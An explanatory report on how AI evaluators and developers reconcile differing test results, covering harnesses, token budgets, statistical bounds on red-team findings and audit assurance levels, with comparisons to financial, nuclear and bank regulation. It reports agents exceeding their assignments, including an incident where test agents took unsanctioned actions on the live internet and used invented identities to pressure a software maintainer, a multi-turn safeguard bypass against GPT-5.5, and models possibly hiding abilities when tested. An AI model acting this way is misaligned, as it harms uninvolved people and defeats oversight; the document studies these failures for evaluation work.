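People almost immediately mixed up results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's did not. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55. The other 37 points come from changing Astra's harness and effort setting. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

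OpenAI had already looked into Sol's low score by reading the model's attempts, as described in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress. OpenAI's staff found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

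This is a good way to find a cause. Reading the attempts suggested an explanation, which OpenAI tested by changing the settings while keeping the model and games the same. The 25 points came from both changes together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look for a fault that made its model seem weak. A developer whose model has scored just below a danger threshold has much less reason to look for such a fault. ARC Prize later ran its own comparison with Astra, and the results support OpenAI's diagnosis.

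### When one team allows a larger budget

Models did up to 59% better in the UK institute's cyber tests when they had ten times the token budget. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens per attempt and an evaluator that allowed 100 million could therefore get different results even if neither made a mistake.

An evaluator can often check this explanation from its own records by counting only the successes that came within the first 10 million tokens. If the evaluator's score then falls to the developer's, the difference in budget probably explains the gap. The check is imperfect when the model knows its budget, because it may work differently when it has more tokens to use.

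OpenAI's playbook recommends describing a score that is still rising as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, since a low success rate may not offer much protection. For example, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, at $200 an attempt, costs $2,000 per success on average, which a criminal group could easily afford. But OpenAI warns that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is. Evaluators therefore need to decide whose budget to imitate, because a result at 100 million tokens is little evidence of what a curious teenager could do and may still underestimate what a hostile state could do.

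### When the tasks differ

In January, METR (2026) moved its tests to the Inspect software and expanded its set of tasks at the same time. It then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates were generally within the old confidence intervals, and METR attributed the changes mainly to the tasks and random noise, and only slightly to the software. It could not retest some models because their developers no longer offered them to the public. An evaluator should therefore investigate a disagreement while it can still use the model.

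A small group of tasks can have a large effect on a result. METR (2026) reported in March that leaving out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, made little difference to most models' 50% time horizons but reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR traced the drop to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and thought those scores seemed legitimate. A model may do better on public tasks than on private ones because it is good at the kind of work in the public set, even if it didn't see those tasks in training.

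Sometimes the developer reports the less impressive figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's results under METR's strictest scoring rule implied that it could complete half of tasks of about 11 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks like METR's favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real research is much messier.

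He is probably right about part of the gap. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. However, the hours may not be comparable. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the project, and it thinks they take longer than someone who does the work every day. A task that takes METR's testers 11 hours might take an experienced OpenAI researcher far less time. OpenAI's average also depends on the mix of tasks, because its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. One can't tell how much of the gap messiness explains without accounting for both the hours and the mix of tasks.

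METR has since changed its measurements again, partly for this reason. METR had warned on its old page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. GPT-5.4's estimates of 13 and 6 hours came from the earlier set of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the new results.

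The new tasks are also harder to score. For example, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. No program can check that judgement, and another team's researchers might be more generous. Two teams could exchange a sample of answers and grade them without knowing each other's marks, to find out whether they disagree about the model or only about what counts as useful.

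### Separating the harness from the tasks

A developer and an evaluator usually differ in several ways at once. Suppose a developer reports that its model breaks its safety instructions in 10% of runs, while an evaluator with its own tasks and its own harness reports 40%. To explain the 30 points, they run the two missing combinations:

| | Developer's harness | Evaluator's harness |
|---|---|---|
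| Developer's tasks | 10% | 30% |
| Evaluator's tasks | 15% | 40% |

Switching to the evaluator's harness adds 20 points on the developer's tasks and 25 on the evaluator's, an average of 22.5. Switching to the evaluator's tasks adds 5 points with the developer's harness and 10 with the evaluator's, an average of 7.5. The two averages add up to the 30-point gap, so the harness accounts for three quarters of it and the tasks for one quarter.

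The averages are necessary because the changes reinforce each other. Changing the harness alone adds 20 points and changing the tasks alone adds 5, but changing both adds 30. Averaging splits the extra 5 points equally between the two causes. Without it, the harness would be credited with 20 points if it were changed first and 25 if it were changed second.

The teams also need enough runs. With 200 independent runs in each of the four cells, both averages have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to show that the harness matters a great deal and that the tasks probably matter too. With only 50 runs per cell, the margin is about 11 points, and the 7.5 points attributed to the tasks could easily be due to chance.

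From the calculation, the teams know to look at the harness, but not whose harness is better. If the evaluator's software sends confusing automatic replies that cause the model to make mistakes, the developer's lower figures may be closer to the truth. If customers run the model with software like the evaluator's, the evaluator's higher figures matter more. The teams would have to read the transcripts to find out.

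Budget, scoring and model version can also vary. With two options for each of the five factors, a complete comparison would need 32 combinations, which few evaluators have the resources to run, so it helps to settle the version and scoring from existing records first.

### Two tests that rank the models in opposite orders

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a new test based on the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in. The test measures how often a model goes beyond its assignment when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, but in the UK institute's simulation, Astra completed unrequested attacks far more often than Sol.

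The model that misbehaved more often in one test misbehaved less often in the other, so something must have affected the two models differently. If both had misbehaved more often in the same test, a stronger temptation in that test might have explained the difference. The rule for counting misbehaviour probably isn't the cause of Astra's 0%, because OpenAI counted any move beyond the authorised target, which should include more cases than the institute's count of completed attacks.

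The safeguards are a more plausible cause, since the institute tested Astra without its cyber filters. OpenAI states that Sol's 48% came from a version without its production safeguards, but does not say in that comparison whether Astra had them. If Astra did, the two models were tested under different conditions. The situations also differed, and Astra may have learned to avoid what happened at Hugging Face without learning to avoid attacks through other people's software.

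OpenAI and the institute could test these explanations by running both models on both sets of tasks, with the safeguards off each time. If Astra still scored 0% on OpenAI's tasks, the tasks or the harness would be the more likely cause. OpenAI's playbook offers little help with the harness because it doesn't settle how outsiders should evaluate misaligned behaviour. It does say that a harness that supports longer work may change the unwanted behaviour evaluators see.

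### Should the developer choose the harness?

OpenAI's playbook is more specific about capability tests, for which OpenAI requests a baseline run through Codex. The argument is that a weak harness makes a model look less capable than it is, as happened to Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Customers also use Codex, and its command-line version is open source, so an evaluator can inspect it.

A Codex baseline also helps to explain disagreements. In the invented comparison, this would mean running the evaluator's tasks on the developer's harness. If the failure rate were 15%, a first estimate would attribute 5 points of the gap between the original 10% and 40% to the tasks and the other 25 to the harness. The evaluator can run this baseline without showing its private tasks to the developer's staff.

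The objection is that the company being assessed then shapes how it is assessed. OpenAI's July post on ARC-AGI-3 went further than the playbook and recommended that people comparing models rely on evaluations that use the company's preferred settings. This is in tension with the playbook's advice that a controlled comparison should use a shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. If each model ran with its developer's settings, the scores would compare whole products and might be a poor measure of the underlying models.

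Reporting both results answers much of the objection when the question is whether a model is dangerously capable, because the higher credible score is the one that matters. Adding a result from Codex, OpenAI's own harness, can raise the highest score but cannot lower it. The same reasoning applies to misbehaviour if the evaluator treats the higher failure rate as the warning. OpenAI could not use Codex to hide what the evaluator found with another harness.

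Some of the objection remains. Unless the evaluator states before testing which result will count, the developer can quote whichever it prefers, and the Astra comparison shows how easily a number is repeated without its label. Running everything twice also takes time. A team with four days, as SecureBio had, might spend most of them on the baseline and never develop a good harness of its own. It could save time by running only a sample of its tasks through Codex.

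An evaluator can also use the developer's software for its own purposes. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts chose their own method of attack and used OpenAI's Codex to build a custom harness that inserted a method of bypassing the safeguards and kept it in place over many turns. The attack got the model to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had provided.

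In the opening example, suppose the evaluator also runs its 100 tasks through the developer's harness and gets 47%, close to the developer's 48%. The two sets of tasks are then probably about equally hard, and most of the gap comes from the harness. If the transcripts show that the model completed tasks without cheating in the evaluator's harness that it abandoned in the developer's, the evaluator's 60% is the better guide to what the model can do, and the developer should apply the stronger safeguards.

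## Should an evaluator check that the evidence is sufficient or search for hidden failures?

Suppose the developer in the opening example accepts the evaluator's 60% and adds stronger safeguards, which must stop all but one in 1,000 dangerous requests. One evaluator could send the model requests until it is clear whether the model meets that limit. This is a sufficiency check, and its sufficiency standard is the limit plus the evidence needed to show that the model meets it. Another evaluator could search for hidden failures, the dangers that the developer's tests did not reveal, by trying anything that might get past the safeguards. A search has no obvious end, so it usually stops when time or money runs out.

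When the results favor the developer, an evaluator checking whether the evidence is sufficient reports that the safeguards meet the standard, meaning that the model fails less often than the limit allows on requests like those tested. This can be true even if a request is known to get through. An evaluator searching for hidden failures reports that it found none. That finding mostly describes the search, in which a particular team, with the tools and time it had, did not find a way past the safeguards. An incompetent team could truthfully report the same about a very dangerous model.

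Safeguards that pass a check of the evidence can also fail when an evaluator searches for ways around them. For example, the UK institute's attack on GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided. An evaluator who sent the same requests without the attack might have seen the model refuse them all.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose each request has the same chance *p* of producing a harmful answer, and the requests are independent of each other. The chance that *n* requests produce no harmful answers at all is

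(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were higher, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of trials without a failure needed to bring the bound below 10% (29), 1% (299) and 0.1% (2,995).

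3,000 clean runs would barely satisfy the developer's rule, and they would probably miss much rarer failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 runs. If people use the model ten million times a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate failures after release, and notes that the estimate depends on what counts as a failure. An evaluator who counts only harmful answers will get a lower estimate than one who also counts every failure to refuse.

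An evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. That may be affordable for short questions, but not for long agent tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on the UK institute's Zero Energy network cost a median of $168 each, and at that price 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good models. A model that fails once in 2,000 requests fails half as often as the developer's limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 requests without a failure. Testing about 4,750 requests and allowing one failure gives the same 95% confidence and raises the model's chance of passing to 31%.

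The evaluator must choose the number of runs in advance, because a tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 3,000 clean runs in a row from almost any model. If the model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, this takes about 19,000 runs on average.

Real tests also break the assumption of independence. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. If each template has 25 prompts and the correlation between their results is 0.1, a standard correction that Kaur describes divides the number of prompts by 3.4. The evaluator's 3,000 prompts then count as roughly 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

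A published zero can be hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reported zero and near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks and allowed the model 30 attempts at each. Readers can't put either number directly into the formula. If a developer reports 0% without giving the total, readers can't be sure there were no failures, because the figure may be rounded.

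The bound also applies only to the conditions that the evaluator sampled. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the test prompts could still resemble what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

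Even a perfect sample of past requests wouldn't protect against an attacker, because attackers don't choose requests at random. Someone who discovers the one request in 100,000 that works can send it repeatedly. For deliberate misuse, whether anyone can find such a request matters more than the average failure rate.

### The case for a standard

In its early post on evaluation, the AI Security Institute hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model over a danger threshold. A developer would then know before testing what it had to show. The evaluator could not raise the requirement after an unexpectedly good result or lower it under pressure to approve a release, and people could compare two models tested against the same standard.

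A developer can also appeal a decision more easily when it rests on a stated standard, because the developer can point to particular runs that the evaluator scored wrongly. An expert's general feeling that a model is unsafe is harder to dispute. Kalkar and colleagues would send technical disputes to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work.

Kaur bases the amount of evidence needed on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It should then allow the release only if the evidence makes "safe" at least 100 times as likely as "unsafe". If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5% of the time, 915 runs without a failure are enough. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator needs 9,204 such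 runs, and if they are 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs 92,097.

The regulator's starting probability and the ratio of the costs are both guesses. But a critic can challenge each number separately, which is harder to do with a vague demand for "strong evidence".

The main objection to standards is that developers will optimise for them. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the rule and keeping the test questions secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends that developers promise not to keep an evaluator's questions or train on them without the evaluator's consent. It also suggests adding marked "canary" data, which could later reveal that a model had been trained on the test. These measures protect the questions, but a developer that knows which dangers the standard covers still has a reason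 to neglect the others.

A standard also leaves out dangers nobody has foreseen. OpenAI built its test of whether models go beyond their assignments only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even a known danger may fall outside the standard's scope. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can correctly find a company's main product well controlled but miss a riskier model that the company uses internally.

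According to the same proposal, there are currently no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. An evaluator who wants to check whether the evidence is sufficient therefore often has to write a standard first or use the developer's.

### How to judge a search that found nothing

An evaluator searching for hidden failures needs only one working attack to prove that an attack is possible. Brundage and colleagues generally favour standard procedures, but they still call loosely structured red teaming essential for finding new kinds of failure.

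Finding a failure doesn't show how often it happens. In the AI Security Institute's early expert red teaming, testers usually tried each scenario only once. Even if a successful attack had worked nine times out of ten when repeated, that would be the success rate for experts who already knew what to do.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret because the result depends on the searchers' skill. Kaur proposes trying the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. The evaluator also needs to estimate how often the procedure produces a harmful result from an acceptably safe model.

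For example, suppose a search succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, one failed search lowers that chance to 10%. If the search also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure lowers it only to 40%. Judging a red team's work therefore requires knowing its success rate against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

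The calculation treats a whole search as one trial. If an expert sends 100 requests, each based on the answer to the last, they count as one trial because they are not independent. A second trial would need another expert to start from scratch without knowing what the first one did.

Kaur says that companies routinely build models with known abilities for this purpose but almost never report how often testers detect them. Reporting that rate would be a fairly easy improvement, but only a partial solution, because nobody can build a reference model for a danger nobody has imagined. The rate would also overstate how well testers search if the real model recognised the test and hid its abilities.

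### When to stop looking

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) try to establish when open-ended testing can stop. They adapt a problem from ecology, that of estimating the chance that the next animal recorded will belong to a new species. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If 3,000 test runs have revealed 40 kinds of failure, and 12 of those appeared only once, the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind is about 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%.

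Testers who check this estimate after every run may stop when it happens to be low. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound that remains valid however often testers check it. They imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is already below some limit. The gambler loses money whenever a new kind appears and wins a little after every run without one. If the gambler becomes rich, the chance is probably below the limit. Early runs usually reveal many new failures, which would bankrupt a gambler who bet from the start, so the method averages over many gamblers who start at different times.

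The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 records of coding agents at work, in which GPT-5.6 Sol helped identify 538 kinds of failure. They set the limit at 10% and the confidence at 95%. With accurate labels for every session, the testers could stop after 3,045 sessions on average. When they used cheaper, imperfect labels and checked only some of them, they needed 896 accurate labels but 8,943 sessions.

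That is a lot of work to show that the next session has less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. Showing that the chance is below one in 100,000 would take at least 300,000 runs, by the rule of three.

The method also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of how people will use the model after release, or that the testers know exactly how the tasks differ from that use. A developer with records of millions of conversations might come close to meeting this assumption for ordinary use. An outside evaluator usually has no such records, and no one can draw a fair sample of future attacks. The method therefore gives a good reason to stop sampling everyday use, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for attacks.

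### When testing harms outsiders

To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators often remove its filters and give it more freedom than it would have with customers. The UK institute, AISI, did this in July 2026, in the comparison that went wrong between two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability.

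In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person that nobody had specifically told the agent to carry out.

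The maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test, rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that the most serious attempts sometimes came close to succeeding, and that alert people, not technical barriers, stopped them.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a failure rate for the models in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

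The institute discovered this behaviour by accident, when its security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action. The team stopped the runs within about an hour. The finding was valuable, but the institute exposed outsiders to the danger in the process.

Since then, AISI has required staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Using a simulated internet instead of the real one protects outsiders, but the model may notice that it isn't real. This was AISI's main reservation about its later test of GPT-6 Astra. For most searches that risk seems worth accepting, because an evaluator can investigate a doubtful result further but may not be able to undo an attack on a real system.

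### How much an auditor takes on trust

In each example so far, the evaluator has received the right model and honest information about it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an auditor has relied on such assumptions.

| Level | Time and access | Main work | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; requests to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Run private tests and some red teaming | Most of what the company says |
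| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some model internals, internal records and interviews across departments | Repeat a sample of the company's tests, attack the safeguards at length, compare policy with practice | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Monitor models and computing power continuously, review major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
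| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware and sites | Make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering, use separate teams with no shared dependencies | That nobody has an entirely new method of evasion |

At the first level, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. In Brundage and colleagues' example, the auditor concludes that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new cyberattacks. This is a claim that nothing was found, and it sensibly includes the length of the search. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra would be shorter than the usual evaluation at even this level.

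At the second level, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They check that the model they tested is the one the company released, and they can discover whether the company reported only its favourable results. In the example, the auditor reproduces the company's capability tests and confirms that it followed its own release rule. This work is closer to verifying that a standard has been met than to searching for hidden failures, although the auditor also spends much of the time on red teaming.

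Auditors at these two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. For example, a company could secretly train a second model. At the third level, auditors would account for all the company's computing power so that they could detect a large hidden training run. They would also have continuous access to relevant internal messages, and the company under audit would no longer pay them.

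A determined company might falsify the records. The fourth level therefore adds hardware that can prove what it has run, short-notice inspections, and rewards for employees who report undisclosed computing. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on the verification of arms control treaties, where each side assumes that the other may cheat.

They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could each cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and the others perhaps in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

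The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not it is favourable, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. None of the levels sets a maximum failure rate or specifies how much evidence would justify a release, so the scheme does not provide the missing standard for sufficient evidence. Its main use is to stop readers from treating a three-week test like a year-long investigation.

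### An evaluation plan that leaves room for search

Kalkar and colleagues come closer to combining the two tasks in their proposal for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which an oversight body inside or outside government would designate to assess AI systems. They define an IVO's role as verifying whether a system meets specified requirements, so they start from the sufficiency check.

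Before testing, the IVO would write and record an evaluation plan. In it, the IVO would specify the question, the system version, its intended use, the people affected, the proposed methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. It would also specify what information it needs from the developer and for how long. The IVO would document and justify any later changes, and the body that oversees IVOs would review any that affected the scope, budget or decision criteria.

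The final report would separate the results of planned tests from anything the evaluators found by exploring further. This matters most for statistical results. If evaluators make 20 unplanned, independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Reporting only that one, as if it had been planned, would be misleading. A working attack needs this separation less, because others can repeat it and confirm that it works, however many attempts failed first.

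Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result. In the opening example, 500 clean requests would only put the failure rate below about 0.6%. An evaluator who ran out of time then could not say whether the safeguards met the 0.1% limit. If the evaluator had to choose between pass and fail, a developer could gain by limiting the evaluator's time or withholding records, since the evaluator would then find less to object to.

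The third result, "insufficient evidence", removes that advantage only if the developer needs a pass before release. If the developer may release the model unless someone has proved it unsafe, that result has the same practical effect as a pass. Kalkar and colleagues treat an IVO's findings as evidence and leave the decision to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers.

The plan allows evaluators to search for hidden failures but does little to encourage it. An IVO would be paid for reaching agreed milestones and following the approved plan, and it could not earn more by finding more failures. The ban on bonuses is reasonable, because evaluators paid for each failure would be tempted to exaggerate minor ones. But it leaves a team that has completed its planned tests with no financial reason to follow up anything odd. Waiting for approval to change the scope could also use up much of a ten-day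 evaluation. Brundage and colleagues also recommend recording methods in advance, but they would let auditors adjust the scope as problems emerge.

The plan could set aside some days for open-ended search and pay for them regardless of what the evaluators find. In the opening example, the evaluator might spend six of its ten days on the 3,000 requests and four on trying to break the safeguards. If the requests revealed no failures but someone found a working attack, the report would include both results, and the developer could not use the first to dismiss the second. After the developer repaired the safeguards, the evaluator would need to run the 3,000 requests again, because the first run tested the system before the repair. The evaluator could also add the new attack, with variants the developer had not seen, to the planned tests for the next model.

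## How do other regulated industries divide checking from independent testing?

Financial auditors and the regulators of reactors, banks, medicines and cars have had decades to work out how much of a company's evidence to check and how much to replace with their own. They have reached quite different answers, partly because they measure different things and partly because some of their methods failed badly.

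### Company accounts: three ways to test an estimate

Company accounts contain many estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on loans that customers are still repaying. The company supplies the figure and the method, assumptions and data behind it, and the auditor decides whether the figure is reasonable. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for this in ISA 540, a standard it revised for accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2019. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* says that bank regulators and auditors wanted the revision to concentrate on new accounting rules, under which banks use models to predict their loan losses.

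The IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)* requires the auditor to use at least one of three approaches:

- Use later events. If a company valued old stock at £2 million in its December accounts and sold it for £1.5 million in February, the auditor can compare the two figures. This is often the best evidence, but the sale has to happen before the auditor signs the report.
- Test how management made the estimate. The auditor examines the method, the main assumptions and the data, and looks for signs that managers chose them to flatter the result. This suits routine estimates that cover many similar items, or a company whose past estimates turned out well.
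- Develop a separate figure or range. This makes more sense when the company's process is weak, when its past estimates were poor, or when the auditor has good data from elsewhere.

Testing management's method is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, and developing a separate figure is close to robustness assessment. But the auditor may base the separate figure partly on management's data or assumptions. Faults in them can then affect that figure, so the auditor must evaluate them too.

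The standard also forbids auditors from designing their work in a way that favours evidence likely to agree with management. An AI evaluator who re-ran a developer's test because it would probably give the same score would break an equivalent rule.

Even a good separate estimate may not show whether a company's figure is wrong. If the auditor's range for a bank's loan losses is £80 million to £120 million, the auditor can't call the bank's estimate of £82 million wrong. But if the bank's other estimates are also near the favourable end of their ranges, the pattern may indicate bias. An earlier version of the IAASB's auditing standard *ISA 540* points out that an outcome different from the estimate does not necessarily mean the accounts were misstated, because things may have happened since that nobody could have known about.

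A companion standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, because employees who know the usual procedures can hide fraud more easily. Auditors might test an account that is normally too small to matter, change the dates of their work, choose samples differently or visit a warehouse unannounced. They can do this without a completely new method, as long as the company can't foresee some of their choices.

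Audit failures are easier to see than successes, because companies usually correct a bad estimate before they publish it. The British construction company Carillion received a clean audit report on its 2016 accounts, announced £845 million of expected losses on its contracts in July 2017 and collapsed six months later. In 2023 Britain's Financial Reporting Council fined the auditor, KPMG, £21 million for its work on Carillion, partly because the auditors had not been sceptical enough of management's judgements. The auditors had worked under the earlier version of ISA 540, which already allowed all three approaches. CPA Ireland (2020) lists more emphasis on professional scepticism among the main changes in the revised version.

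### Nuclear power: recalculating a sample

A company that wants to build or modify an American reactor has to show that the reactor would survive certain accidents. For example, if the reactor lost its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200 °F. The company supplies the design and its computer calculations of what would happen in these accidents. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the calculations and repeat some of them with the NRC's own software.

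The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes separate programs for different parts of the physics: TRACE for the flow of water and heat in an accident, FAST for the condition of the fuel, SCALE and PARCS for the nuclear reaction, and MELCOR for the course of a severe accident. The NRC calls this work "confirmatory", but it is more than replication because it tests the same claim with a different program.

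The staff do not recalculate everything. The NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016) tells them to do it when a design has new features that the agency has little experience of approving, or when the company has departed from an accepted method and its justification raises fundamental concerns. They may also do it when they need to confirm how a part of the plant would respond to an accident, or whether the design follows the NRC's rules. In deciding, they consider:

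- how much margin there is between the result and the limit;
- how cautious the company's assumptions are, and how well the staff understand them;
- how important the equipment is to safety;
- whether the NRC has already approved the method or a similar design.

Before NRC staff recalculate a company's results, their manager should approve the need for the calculation and the reason they can't rely on the application alone. Even then, they recalculate only a sample of the company's cases. The guide warns against recalculating just to be cautious, or repeating the work for a value that the NRC has already approved in a similar design.

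If a company calculated a peak temperature of 2,150 °F for a new type of fuel, the result would be a strong candidate for recalculation because the margin is thin and the design is new. The same reasons apply to the model that scored 48% against a threshold of 50%. A result of 1,500 °F for a familiar design, calculated with an approved method, probably would not be a strong candidate.

The guide also tells the staff to use realistic assumptions, even where the company has used cautious ones. If the company gets 2,150 °F with cautious assumptions and the staff get 1,900 °F with realistic ones, the two results may be consistent. If the staff get 2,300 °F, something is probably wrong, but they still can't reject the application because of their own calculation. They have to ask the company to explain the discrepancy on the official record, and they base their conclusion on that record. This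 rule protects the company from a mistake in the NRC's software, but it also means the independent result serves mainly to prompt questions to the company.

The NRC's calculations can share errors with the applicant's even when the software is separate. NRC staff often enter design values from the application into their own software, so a wrong value would affect both calculations. For new fuels designed to withstand accidents better, the NRC is getting materials data from the fuel manufacturers, among other sources, to develop and validate its software. It considers its own calculations especially important for these fuels because there is less data on them and the results are more uncertain.

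The NRC's *Licensee Qualification for Performing Safety Analyses in Support of Licensing Actions* (1983) reports that a large percentage of the errors found in complex safety analyses came from the user rather than the program. This is evidence that a second team can be useful even if it uses the same software. The NRC then reviewed whether companies could prepare the input, run the program and interpret the output. The reviews included comparisons of the companies' results with experiments and data from working plants, and they took a lot of staff time, according to a later NRC supplement. Under guidelines that the NRC (1999) describes, companies using approved methods could set up their own training and checks, notify the agency and keep the documents ready for an audit.

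Reviews of calculations have sometimes failed. The NRC had accepted the Maine Yankee plant's case for running at higher power when, in December 1995, an anonymous letter alleged that the plant had relied on inadequate accident calculations. That letter, rather than the NRC's normal review, led to a special assessment of the plant in the summer of 1996. The NRC (1997) then listed the adequacy of its own reviews of the computer programs used for such calculations among the issues it had to resolve.

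The NRC also checks whether its own software suits the problem. In one case, before using TRACE and PARCS together, NRC staff listed the physical processes that mattered in the accident, ranked them by importance and compared the programs' predictions with evidence for each. AI evaluators have far fewer known results to check a new harness against.

### Bank stress tests: should the regulator publish its models?

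The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, relies less on the companies' own analysis. The largest banks supply detailed data on their loans, investments and income. The Fed invents a severe recession, specifying unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and uses its own models to calculate how much each bank would lose over nine quarters. It uses the results to help set each bank's required capital, the money from shareholders that can absorb losses.

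The first exercise, in 2009, started with the banks' own loss estimates, which supervisors then challenged and adjusted. The supervisors concluded that 10 of the 19 largest banks together needed about $75 billion more capital. Once the Fed used its own models, it could also compare banks on the same assumptions, which is difficult when each bank calculates its own losses.

But an independent model tests only the scenario it is given. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The Fed had not yet included the bank in its stress tests, and the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay low. Testing the bank against that scenario would probably not have revealed the problem, whoever had written the model.

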